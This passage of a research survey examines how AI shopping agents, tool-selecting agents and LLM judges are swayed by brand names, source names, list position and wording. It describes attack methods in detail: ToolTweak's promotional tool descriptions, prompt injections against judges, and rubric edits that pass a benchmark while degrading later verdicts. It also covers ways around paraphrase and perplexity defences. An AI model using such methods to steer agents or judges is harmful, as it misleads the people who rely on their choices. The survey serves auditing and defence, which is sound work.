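The models also favored a name more when it suited the item, as a careful reader might. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single rating per source misses such differences, so an auditor should test names on the kind of item the agent will handle.

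A model's answers to general questions about sources can be a poor guide to its choices. Khan and colleagues found that agreement between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a similar gap for brands. When models were asked to name a brand in a category, they gave the same answer 89% of the time, but they picked that brand only 31% of the time when asked to choose.

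Many models treated a source's name, web address and social media handle alike, as long as they looked similar. When the handle looked different from the name, the source lost some of its advantage. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, 53% under its handle on X, "@apfactcheck", and 51% under the address of its X page. The model may be responding partly to how a name looks, which is why Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could create deceptive identities.

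One test used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects articles about the same event from different outlets. For each event, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and they chose right-leaning outlets' articles more often under the other outlets' names. The test shows that names affect the choice, but not how often the better article lost, because it had no independent measure of the articles' quality.

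Telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for some sources, and sometimes increased it. Telling models what to value worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. The shopping agents in the mock shop responded to instructions in the same way.

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting facts tended to favor claims from governments over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from individuals. An adversary could exploit even this sensible preference by making a claim appear to come from a government or newspaper.

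### A famous brand against a better product

A brand name can decide every choice when products are otherwise identical, but almost none when they clearly differ. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) listed one real skincare brand with nine invented ones. When all ten products had the same price, rating, reviews and description, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

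The researchers then compared a real brand with an invented one that had better specifications. The models recommended the real brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product, so brand acted mainly as a tiebreaker. Tests with batteries and USB cables, which are easier to compare than skincare, produced similar results.

According to Chu and Hou, a rating lead of 0.075 stars is enough for the unknown brand to win half the time, but this figure pools models that behave very differently. With the smallest lead tested, about 0.1 stars, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. An auditor who used the pooled figure would greatly underestimate Claude's preference for known brands.

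The tiebreaker test and the web searches gave agents different evidence, which may explain why the tiebreaker result and the 68% figure from the web searches seem to conflict. Chu and Hou listed every product's specifications in the same form, so the better one was obvious. In the web searches, agents had to find the requirements in extracts of uneven quality, and some facts were missing. Also, one test changed the product's brand, while the other concerned the site that offered it. Names probably affect the choice less when listings are clear and complete.

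An unknown brand can also beat a famous one by making a false claim. When Chu and Hou gave the invented brand made-up clinical evidence and kept the specifications equal, it won 73% of the time, ranging from 55% with Claude to 99% with Gemini. They estimate that such wording is worth as much as 0.17 stars. A principal who tries to correct an agent's brand preference by telling it to look for evidence may therefore make the agent easier to deceive.

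Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested the effect of brand names on full product pages. They had four models rank five pages in response to a shopping question. On one page, they replaced the brand, product names and web address with invented ones and kept the facts unchanged. The page ranked significantly lower under the unfamiliar name. Rewriting it in styles used for generative engine optimization (GEO) hardly improved its rank.

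The same study collected 19,200 answers about the Italian market from three AI search services. The services cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. This advantage appeared both with and without web search. It is weaker evidence of bias than the page test, because popular brands may also be better or easier to buy.

### Global and local brands

Early work suggested that models simply prefer global brands, but the preference depends on how the buyer asks. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that four models from that period tended to connect global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. When the buyer named a home country and said that both options cost the same, three of the four usually recommended the local brand:

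| Model | Local brand recommended |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | 23% |

GPT-4o's preference also varied by type of product. It recommended the local brand at least 98% of the time for shoes, clothing and drinks, but less than 2% of the time for electronics. This test offered "a global brand" and "a local brand" without naming either, so it measures the response to those words and is weak evidence of how an actual local company would fare.

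The language of a question can also affect which suppliers a model names. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that global suppliers dominated the answers to questions in English, while the same question in the local language produced a local supplier in every run. An audit only in English could therefore find a bias that most of a service's customers never encounter, or miss one that affects them.

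### Borrowing a favoured name

The swaps by Song and colleagues show that an agent responds to the displayed address, but a seller normally cannot make a search service show Walmart's address for a page hosted elsewhere. The easiest honest way to use Walmart's name is to sell on its marketplace. Many favoured sources also let outsiders sell or publish on them. In scholarly search, for example, all 12 models gave positive scores to GitHub Pages, where anyone can publish a website.

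The owner of a favoured site can profit from this. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally suitable products and picks the one on the favoured site 70% of the time, the median in the shopping swaps. In 100 such choices, a seller on the disliked site makes 30 sales and, at $10 profit each, earns $300. On the favoured site it would make 70 sales and need only $4.29 from each to earn the same amount, so the site could charge up to $5.71 per sale before the seller would earn more by leaving. This calculation applies only when the products are about equally suitable, and the fee would be on top of anything the seller pays for a better position on the page.

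Impersonation and paid placement need different evidence. Khan and colleagues raise impersonation as a risk but do not test it. In a closed test, an auditor could show an agent the same page under a real outlet's address, a lookalike address and an unfamiliar one. If the agent favors the page more under the lookalike address than under the unfamiliar one, it is vulnerable to impersonation.

Field evidence would have to show whether search services retrieve imitation pages and how long those pages stay up. For paid placement, an auditor would need to publish the same material on a favoured publisher's site and on the seller's own, then record separately how often live agents retrieve each version and how often they choose it once retrieved. Otherwise, if the publisher's page ranks higher in search, the test would wrongly attribute that advantage to the agent's bias.

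## Testing whether tool descriptions decide which service an agent calls

To send an email or look up a weather forecast, a language model must call a tool, which is an outside program or service that does the job. Several developers often offer tools for the same job. The model chooses between them by reading the name, description and list of input fields that each developer has written, such as "to", "subject" and "body" for an email. It does not see the program itself.

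The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets one application connect a model to tools from many independent developers. The application fetches the list of tools from each developer's server and sends the combined list to the model with the user's request. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, and the application makes the call. Developers therefore write nearly all the information the agent has about their tools, while the application sets the order of the list.

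### Adding claims to a description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited tool descriptions and let the edited tools compete with unedited ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B called suitably edited tools more than ten times as often as the unedited ones.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) adapted these edits into a fixed text claiming that the tool is the most effective and agents should use it whenever possible, that a well-known AI company trusts it, that its developer actively maintains it, and that it has many users. They added the text to one of five interchangeable tools at a time. An even split would give each tool 20% of the calls. With the text added, the edited tool's average share rose to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 89% for Grok 3 Mini.

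These claims, like the randomly assigned endorsements in the mock shop, carried no information about which tool was better, because every tool received the same text in turn.

### Uneven choices without an adversary

Agents also choose unevenly when nobody is trying to steer them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real services. The services in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and any of them could handle the group's 100 requests. Seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once.

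The researchers measured unevenness as

½ × Σ |P_i − 1/K|

where P_i is tool i's share of the calls and K the number of tools. The result is the fraction of calls that would have to move to make the shares equal. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, it is (0.4 + 4 × 0.1)/2, or 0.4. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the same measure for positions in the list and averaged the two.

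The averages ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 mini. These figures are high, because even a model that always called the same tool would average only 0.4, scoring 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions. A model that always called the first tool listed would have the same average, with the two scores reversed. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.25 for tools and 0.50 for positions. An auditor should report the two scores separately, because they call for different remedies. Shuffling the list for every request would spread the benefit of position across the tools, but it would not change a preference for a particular tool.

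To find out what explained these preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each tool's share with seven features, including its age, the length of its description and its promotional words. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning, but the evidence for this is weak. Only two of the 21 correlations reported for three models were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Together, the seven features explained 14% of the variation in share for GPT-4.1 mini, about as much as seven random features would explain with only 50 tools.

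Changing the text gave clearer results. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, on average about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls moved to a different tool. In one group the swap reversed the two tools' popularity, while in another it had little effect. Scrambling the tools' names had smaller and less predictable effects.

Training data can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B further on generated articles about one language-detection service, totaling about 3.5 million words and word fragments. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the first third of training. That is still below the 20% it would receive if calls were split evenly, and a real developer's text would make up a far smaller part of a model's training data. The baseline was the model before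 this training, so some of the change could come from extra training of any kind.

### Changing one part of a listing at a time

The most controlled test is by Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* They started from the listings of 367,174 MCP tools. The 169 tools named "send_email" used 78 different sets of input fields. They then built tools for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and two common jobs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

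Each comparison used two, three or five tools whose listings differed in only one part. For names and fields, one version was common in real listings and the other was less common. For descriptions, one version was brief and the other also explained the fields. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and used a conditional logit to separate the effect of each edit from the effect of position. The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, all with reasoning off or set to a minimum.

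The table counts the effects in comparisons of three tools.

| Part of the listing | Significant effects | Of these, in favour of the common or fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Input fields | 23 of 28 | 22 |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 6 |

Input fields also had the largest effects. Their median significant coefficient was 3.82, which makes a tool about 46 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical rival. The median for server names was 1.48, or about four times as likely.

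This ranking depends partly on the edits Li and colleagues chose. Renaming a field from "to" to "recipient_id" changes what the tool seems to need, but renaming a tool from "create_issue" to "create_github_issue" changes very little. A bolder name might have a larger effect. The choice of edits also explains why the ranking seems to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where changes to the fields mattered least. That study scrambled only the explanations of the fields, whereas Li and colleagues changed the fields' names and structure.

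Fuller descriptions helped less when rivals had them too. In the email task, the coefficient for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 3.50 when one of three tools had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did. The pooled figure of 0.55 hides this reversal, so an auditor should test an edit against the mix of listings the agent will choose from.

In the ordering task, when two tools differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one 92% to 100% of the time. The order in which an application lists tools can therefore determine which developer's tool the model calls.

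### Bias or a judgement of fit

A preference for clear input fields is a bias only if it depends on something the principal does not value. Li and colleagues explored this by changing one of two email tools and recording how often the models chose the changed tool. The table gives the range of these rates across the five models.

| Change to the tool | Chosen |
|---|---|
| "to" renamed "recipient_id" | 1–10% |
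| The same, with matching explanations of the fields in both tools | 40–50% |
| "to" renamed "receiver" | 35–51% |
| "body" renamed "text" | 46–55% |
| Optional field for copying in other people, not needed | 45–63% |
| The same field, when the user asks to copy someone in | 100% |
| The same field and request, but with "to" renamed "recipient_id" | 53–100% |

A tool's field names are evidence about whether it will deliver the principal's email. "Recipient_id" suggests an internal number, but the requests gave only an email address, so avoiding that tool was a sensible guess. The name "receiver" made the agent much less reluctant to choose the tool than "recipient_id" did, even though the word "receiver" never appeared in the requests. Once both tools included explanations of their fields, the reluctance to choose the tool with "recipient_id" largely disappeared.

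The wording of the request also affected which tool the models chose. One of the GitHub tasks needs the owner and name of a code repository. All five models preferred the tool with separate fields for these when the request gave them separately. This preference weakened in every model when the request gave them as a single path, and Qwen3.7-Plus then preferred the tool with a single field.

The strongest evidence that the models judge which tool fits a request comes from requests to copy someone in. Only one of the two tools could do this, and every model chose it every time, even when it was listed second. Without such a request, the models had chosen the first tool 81% to 100% of the time, so an explicit requirement can completely override their preference for the first tool.

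Fit doesn't explain all of the models' choices. In the ordering task, both tools listed the same three fields with the same types, but one tool grouped them inside a single object. Four of the five models still leaned towards the ungrouped version when choosing among three tools. The last row of the table shows a more serious mistake. When the field name was less clear, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the only suitable tool 53% to 67% of the time, and otherwise chose a tool that couldn't copy anyone in.

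Avoiding unclear fields is therefore mostly reasonable when the agent has no other information, but it becomes a bias when it outweighs a stated requirement. To judge whether avoiding grouped fields is also a bias, the auditor would need to run the tools, which Li and colleagues did not do. Avoiding them is justified if calls with grouped fields fail more often, but not if they succeed equally often.

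The same distinction applies to developers. Renaming "recipient_id" to "to" makes a tool easier to use if the tool accepts email addresses, but misdescribes the tool if it needs an internal number.

### Optimised names and descriptions

Sneh and colleagues' adaptive attack, ToolTweak, searches for the tool name and description that attract the most calls, but it cannot change the input fields. In the main experiments, it had access to rival listings, a sample of users' requests and how often agents called each tool. Without any requests or rival listings, the tool still received about 60% of calls, compared with about 80% with full information.

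The researchers tested a defence in which the agent's model first paraphrases every description in neutral language. They also reran ToolTweak's search against an agent that used this defence. The table gives the edited tool's average share of calls. Without any edit, the tool's average share was 19% to 20%.

| Agent | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak adapted to paraphrasing | Four fixed claims | Four fixed claims, paraphrased |
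|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed claims beat ToolTweak's search on five of the six agents, so an adversary facing an undefended agent has little need to optimise. Paraphrasing removed most of the gain from the fixed claims but less of the gain from ToolTweak, probably because it rewrites only descriptions, while ToolTweak also changes the tool's name, which can itself contain a claim.

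With DeepSeek Chat, ToolTweak still gained about 29 points after paraphrasing, and about 40 once the attack was adapted. With Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adapting the attack brought the gain all the way back to its level before paraphrasing.

ToolTweak's figures without a defense are somewhat too high because they report the best of ten rounds, each scored on 100 requests. If agents truly chose all ten versions 50% of the time, the best version's measured share would still be up to about 58%. Some of the apparent benefit of paraphrasing may therefore come from testing the winning text again, since its score would tend to fall even without paraphrasing. This can't explain most of the 33-point fall with DeepSeek Chat.

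Sneh and colleagues also found that a perplexity filter would not catch the edited descriptions, as with model-written product descriptions. The edited descriptions were usually much longer than the originals, and they suggest that a filter could combine length with perplexity.

### Why interchangeable tools are the exposed case

The wording of a tool's description matters most when several tools appear to do the same job, because even a weak preference can decide which one the agent calls. Developers who charge per call then lose income to a rival whose tool is no better. If only one tool fits the request, the agent has a reason to choose it however the others are described.

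The principal loses nothing if the tools really are equivalent, but tools with similar listings can differ in accuracy, speed or price. False claims can also make an unsuitable tool look equivalent, as in the *Toolflation* markets.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the agent. A small model, Qwen3 14B, first picks out the tools that can do the job, and the system then chooses one of them at random. This reduced their combined measure of unevenness from 0.38 to 0.09. In a separate test with eight tools per request, 99.6% of the tools the small model picked were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones.

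Random choice removes the reward for persuasive wording among the tools that pass the filter, but it also gives a poor tool as many calls as a good one. The filter reads the same listings as the agent, so a false claim about what a tool can do might still get through. A developer could also list the same tool several times. Five copies against four rivals would receive about 56% of the calls.

To choose well, an agent needs information that the tools' developers did not write. The number of times each tool has been called is one option, but it partly reflects past biases, and developers can inflate it by calling their own tools. Records of how often each tool returned a correct answer, how long it took and what it cost would be more useful. A platform could collect these by sending the same test requests to every tool, and display them in a field that developers cannot edit.

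Such tests need to be fairly large. With 200 separate test calls to each of two tools, success rates of 95% and 90% are not quite significantly different at the 5% level. The platform would also have to repeat the tests, because a developer can change the program after passing. To check that an agent uses the records, an auditor can swap them between two otherwise identical tools and see whether the agent switches to the tool that now has the better record.

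## Choosing defences and checking them against an adversary who adapts

Position and wording need different defences because shuffling changes an item's position but not its wording. If an agent's software shuffles eight identical offers before the model reads them, each offer gets 12.5% of purchases on average. This holds even for GPT-4.1, which would buy the top-left offer 37% of the time on a fixed page. The model is as biased as before, but no seller can profit from a better position. The principal still loses when the best offer lands in a position that the model neglects.

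The principal's own software has to shuffle the offers, because a platform that sells positions in its listings has no reason to randomise them. An agent that works from a screenshot reads the offers in the platform's order unless its software extracts them first. Shuffling also discards useful information if the original order reflected relevance.

An edited title stays with the product, so it can work wherever the product appears. The principal can reduce the title's effect by showing the model less of the seller's text, checking the text's claims, or using a judge that responds to the text differently.

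### The options and their weak points

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | What an adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order or rotation | Spreads the advantage of each place over all items | Nothing for one shuffle; one call for each further order | List the same item several times |
| Hiding names | Removes brand, site or author | Loses real evidence about reliability | Mention the name in the text |
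| Standard fields | Replaces free text with set facts, such as price and size | Misses merits that have no field | Enter false values |
| Rewriting inputs | A second model restates every item in neutral language | Extra calls; may distort honest text | Use claims that survive the rewrite |
| Statistical correction | Subtracts the average effect of measured features | Needs data; may remove real quality | Use other features, or pick the best edit for each item |
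| Instruction to ignore a feature | Tells the model what should not count | Almost nothing, but may change other preferences | Often continue as before |
| Judge from another model family | Avoids the preferences of one known model | New tests | Use preferences that most models share |
| Panel | Averages several judges or takes a vote | One call for each judge | Use preferences that most models share |
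| Limit on repeated scoring | Gives the adversary fewer results to learn from | Delays honest corrections | Practise on a private copy of the model |
| Secret or changing judge | Makes practice less useful | Makes decisions harder to compare and contest | Use edits that work on most models |
| Human review | A person checks close or costly decisions | Staff time | Win by a clear margin |

Several simple defences have done badly in tests. Telling shopping agents to ignore position left most of their position bias in place, hiding site names removed only part of the models' source preferences, and style control barely reduced BITE's gains.

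Human reviewers who see only close decisions can miss successful attacks, because an attack can make a weak offer a clear winner. They should also see high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest. They need the original evidence too, because the judging model's explanation may leave out what influenced its decision.

### What defences cost honest users

A defence that blocks attacks can also block or distort honest submissions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, measured both effects with RobustJudge, a program that runs 15 attacks and eight defences on judge models. A weak model wrote deliberately poor answers, people confirmed that they were poor, and the attacks then tried to raise their scores. In pointwise judging, an attack succeeds if

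(s₁ − s₀)/10 − (q₁ − q₀) > 0

where s₀ and s₁ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and q₀ and q₁ are a separate measure of the answer's quality, from 0 to 1. The second term prevents a real improvement from counting as manipulation. But the test counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of five.

The table shows the results for machine translation. For the three detectors, "Honest scoring kept" means the share of honest answers accepted, and for the other defences it means how well the judge's normal scores were preserved. The figures without a defence are calculated from the reported reductions.

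| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest scoring kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| Splitting words into unusual fragments | 17% | 30% |
| Perplexity filter, section by section | 22% | 40% |
| Asking a language model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Perplexity filter, whole text | 28% | 43% |
| Structured format that separates instructions from answers | 60% | 84% |
| Markers around the answer | 61% | 93% |
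| Warning in the instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Repeating the instructions after the answer | 64% | 92% |

Markers, warnings and repeated instructions gave no protection. The structured format did slightly better than its row suggests, because its own starting rate was 66%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model-based detector offers the best balance. Their combined measure averages the share of successful attacks and the loss of honest scoring, which gives the detector (27.3 + 33.3)/2, or 30.3%. Using no defence scores 29.9%, so even the defence they prefer is no improvement on this measure. The average also gives both figures equal weight, which makes sense only if attacks are about as common as honest answers. If attacks are rare, the detector mainly rejects a third of honest work.

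Eight of the 15 attacks are fixed texts that do not change when a defence is added, so an adaptive adversary might succeed more often than the table shows. Most of the fixed attacks are also prompt injections, and a detector that recognises those may miss a padded answer.

Changing the judge did not solve the problem either. JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, had the lowest average rate of successful attacks, while GPT-4o had the smallest average rise in scores. The stronger reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

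### Why agreement with people is a poor test of a defence

Developers often choose a judging method by how closely its verdicts match those of people, but a method can improve on this measure while becoming easier to exploit. *Judging the Judges* compared nine methods across five judges. A combined method did best on natural conversations. In this method, the judge scores five criteria, reasons step by step and sees each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie.

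The table compares this method with simply asking for a verdict. It uses 400 pairs from MT-Bench that have human verdicts and 200 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. The last column uses 50 pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other, and gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar | Preference for the longer answer |
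|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | 0.40 → 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | 0.24 → 0.36 |

The gains on MT-Bench for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are statistically significant, even after correction for testing 20 combinations. But four of the five judges favoured padding more under the combined method. With only 50 pairs, the change for any one judge is uncertain, but a principal worried about padding would have no reason to adopt the method.

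Its mixed results on the two benchmarks come partly from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares more ties can agree with them more often. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as an error. Reversing the order alone lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A principal could send these ties to a person, which would replace the errors with extra work.

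Step-by-step reasoning alone did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark. It also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, averaged over both answer orders. Under the combined method, these preferences were 0.73 and 0.74. Two people who compared 30 of the markdown pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so a large preference remained for an adversary to exploit.

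Having a judge set its criteria before it sees the answers may also help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges applied different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. Writing the criteria down first and using them for every pair substantially reduced this inconsistency.

### Checking a judge with a small set of tests

Auditors can generate many of these tests automatically. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from RAND, a US research institute. The tool rewrites sample answers and checks whether the judge responds as it should. Some rewrites change the correct verdict, while others change only the layout, wording or length. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks, with 10 to 16 samples in most tests.

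The results for school essays, which the judges marked from 1 to 6, do not support the paper's conclusion that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. After layout changes, the judges gave the expected score 35% to 52.5% of the time, depending on the change. They gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time when they received an unchanged essay again, so the layout changes did no visible harm beyond the judges' ordinary errors. Each judge marked only ten essays, so one verdict changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

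The tool lets a person correct each test before use. When a model edited 16 records of agents at work to introduce a violation, people had to correct 14 of them. Its edits to simpler texts needed no corrections.

### What a panel can and cannot dilute

A panel protects against a preference that few of its members share. Suppose a panel averages three judges' scores for an answer. An edit that adds 1.5 points to one judge's score and nothing to the others' raises the mean by 0.5, as does an edit that adds 0.5 points to all three. If the principal adds six judges that share the common preference but not the first judge's peculiarity, the first edit raises the mean by only 1.5/9, or about 0.17 points, while the second still raises it by 0.5.

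Using the median can cancel the effect of the first edit. If all three judges would give the original answer a 6, raising one score to 7.5 leaves the median at 6. But if they would give it 5, 6 and 7, raising the 5 to 6.5 also raises the median to 6.5. The second edit raises the median by 0.5 in both cases.

Correlated errors also limit how much accuracy a panel adds. If k judges have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

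k/(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. If the correlation is 0.7, for example, three judges are worth 1.25 independent ones, nine are worth 1.36, and no number is worth more than 1.43. Judges from different developers may do better, but the auditor has to measure their correlation on the principal's own task.

Dev and colleagues found no gain from a mixed panel on 32 edited agent records. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 29 correctly, and so did the best panel of three judges.

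A panel of judges should help most against edits that an adversary has tuned to one judge, since most of BITE's winning answers failed with a different judge. It should help least against padding, because all five judges in that study appeared to reward length.

### Testing a new rubric on the decisions it will govern

A rubric is the written guide to what a judge should reward. Editing one is easy, but it may also give the editor control over the verdicts. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edited rubric can pass a benchmark and still badly degrade the judge's decisions outside that benchmark.

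The experiment used pairs of datasets of human preferences. One served as the benchmark for approving a rubric, and the other represented the decisions the judge would later make. A program repeatedly had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the rubric for a Qwen3 14B judge. The program gave DeepSeek-V3 the judge's mistakes on the benchmark as errors to fix, but on the other dataset it presented the judge's correct verdicts as errors. It then kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark examples.

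In the worst case, which concerned harmful answers, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the other dataset, only slightly above chance. The same rubric also lowered the accuracy of two judges not used in the search, by 19 and 22 percentage points.

Reading the rubric would probably not have revealed the problem. In blind comparisons, both language models and people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

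Ding and colleagues tested whether common precautions would help. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, that remained on the second dataset.

| Benchmark and later decisions | No precaution | Vote of three judges | Approval on two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 9.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 27.9 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
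| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting did little because all three judges followed the same rubric. A bad rubric biases every judge's vote, just as an edit that works on every judge does.

Losses this large are unlikely to be accidental. When the researchers tuned rubrics only for benchmark performance, the Qwen judge lost at most 4.7 points on the other datasets and gained 2.4 on one. The attack also needs labelled examples of the later decisions, which an employee or contractor is more likely to have than an applicant. But a 4.7-point loss is larger than most benchmark gains from a better rubric, so every rubric change needs a test on real decisions that the person who made it has never seen.

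### Limiting what an adversary can learn

Limiting how many edits an adversary can try reduces what they gain by picking the best one. In the earlier example, where the adversary picks the edit with the highest noisy score, 25 attempts brought a real gain of 0.35 points. By the same formula, five attempts bring 0.21 points and 100 bring 0.45. The first few attempts matter most, so only a tight limit achieves much.

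A limit also doesn't stop adversaries from practising on a private account with the same model, and some edits, such as the fixed claims in the tool experiments, need no practice.

Picking one of several judges at random makes each result less informative to an adversary but does not lower the average gain. An edit that gains 1.5 points with one of three judges gains 0.5 on average, the same as with a panel of all three, though using one judge costs a third as much. If an applicant can submit the same work three times, with a judge drawn at random each time, and keep the best score, the chance of meeting the susceptible judge at least once is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. The principal should therefore assign a judge once and keep that judge for every resubmission. It also has to correct for differences in leniency, or equally good applicants will get different scores.

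Keeping the internals of PAI-Judge, a commercial service on Alibaba's cloud platform, secret delayed an attack but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues tested the service without access to those internals. Standard attacks had little effect, but they still raised scores substantially by combining text optimised by a search program with long additions at the end.

### Why a published rule changes what it measures

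People respond to a rule once they know it, so a rule that worked on past data may stop working. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury announces a rule for accepting people, and the contestant then changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. The jury wants to accept those who deserved it before they changed anything, so it has to account for these changes when it chooses the rule.

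Suppose a marketplace admits suppliers that score at least 7 out of 10. Admission is worth $400, and raising the score by one point without improving the service costs $200. Suppliers that deserve between 5 and 7 will then pay to reach 7. If the marketplace expects this, it can raise the bar to 9, so that only suppliers that deserve more than 7 get in. But a supplier that deserves 7.5 then has to spend $300 on inflating its score to be admitted.

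If a language model cuts the cost of padding to $10 per point, no minimum score will work, because a supplier that deserves a 1 can reach 10 for $90. The marketplace then has to score something harder to fake, such as its own delivery records.

For the same reason, a statistical correction can fail after a principal introduces it. Its coefficients describe how people wrote before the correction gave them a reason to write differently. Once long answers lose points, adversaries move to features that the correction does not measure.

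People disagree about whether to disclose judges and rubrics. Those who favour secrecy argue that exact knowledge helps attackers. For example, optimised product texts gained far less when the ranking script changed. A seller who knows the model and the prompt can also practise without leaving a trace on the platform.

The case for disclosure is that secrecy rarely keeps everyone equally uninformed. The platform, former employees and sellers with money for experiments can learn how a judge behaves, while an honest seller may not know which true facts to include. Applicants cannot contest a rule they have never seen, and outside researchers cannot find its faults. A known rule can also lead to real improvement. If sellers know that a purchasing agent gives weight to fast delivery, some will deliver faster.

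These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. A principal can publish what it values, which evidence it accepts and how to appeal, while keeping the exact model, prompt and test cases private. An independent auditor should see everything. This arrangement gives honest participants most of what they need, though it will not satisfy applicants who want to check a particular decision themselves. The principal should still test its defences against someone who knows how they work, because the private details may leak.

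### A complete audit of a purchasing agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy office equipment on an online marketplace. The company places 2,000 orders a month at an average price of $100, choosing from eight offers each time. The results below are invented, but a real audit would use the same calculations.

Both the sellers and the platform could manipulate the agent. Sellers write the titles and descriptions and earn $10 on each sale, while the platform sets the order of the offers and attaches labels. The company values price, suitability, delivery and reliability. Before any testing, it decides that the agent may buy alone only if the 95% interval for an adversary's gain stays below 3 points and an attack costs the company less than $0.50 an order on average.

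The auditor fixes the model version, instructions and reasoning setting, then collects past orders. In each order, the auditor picks one offer at random to treat as the adversary's. That offer wins 12.5% of the time on an unedited page and 30% of the time when it is listed first, so the platform could sell the first position.

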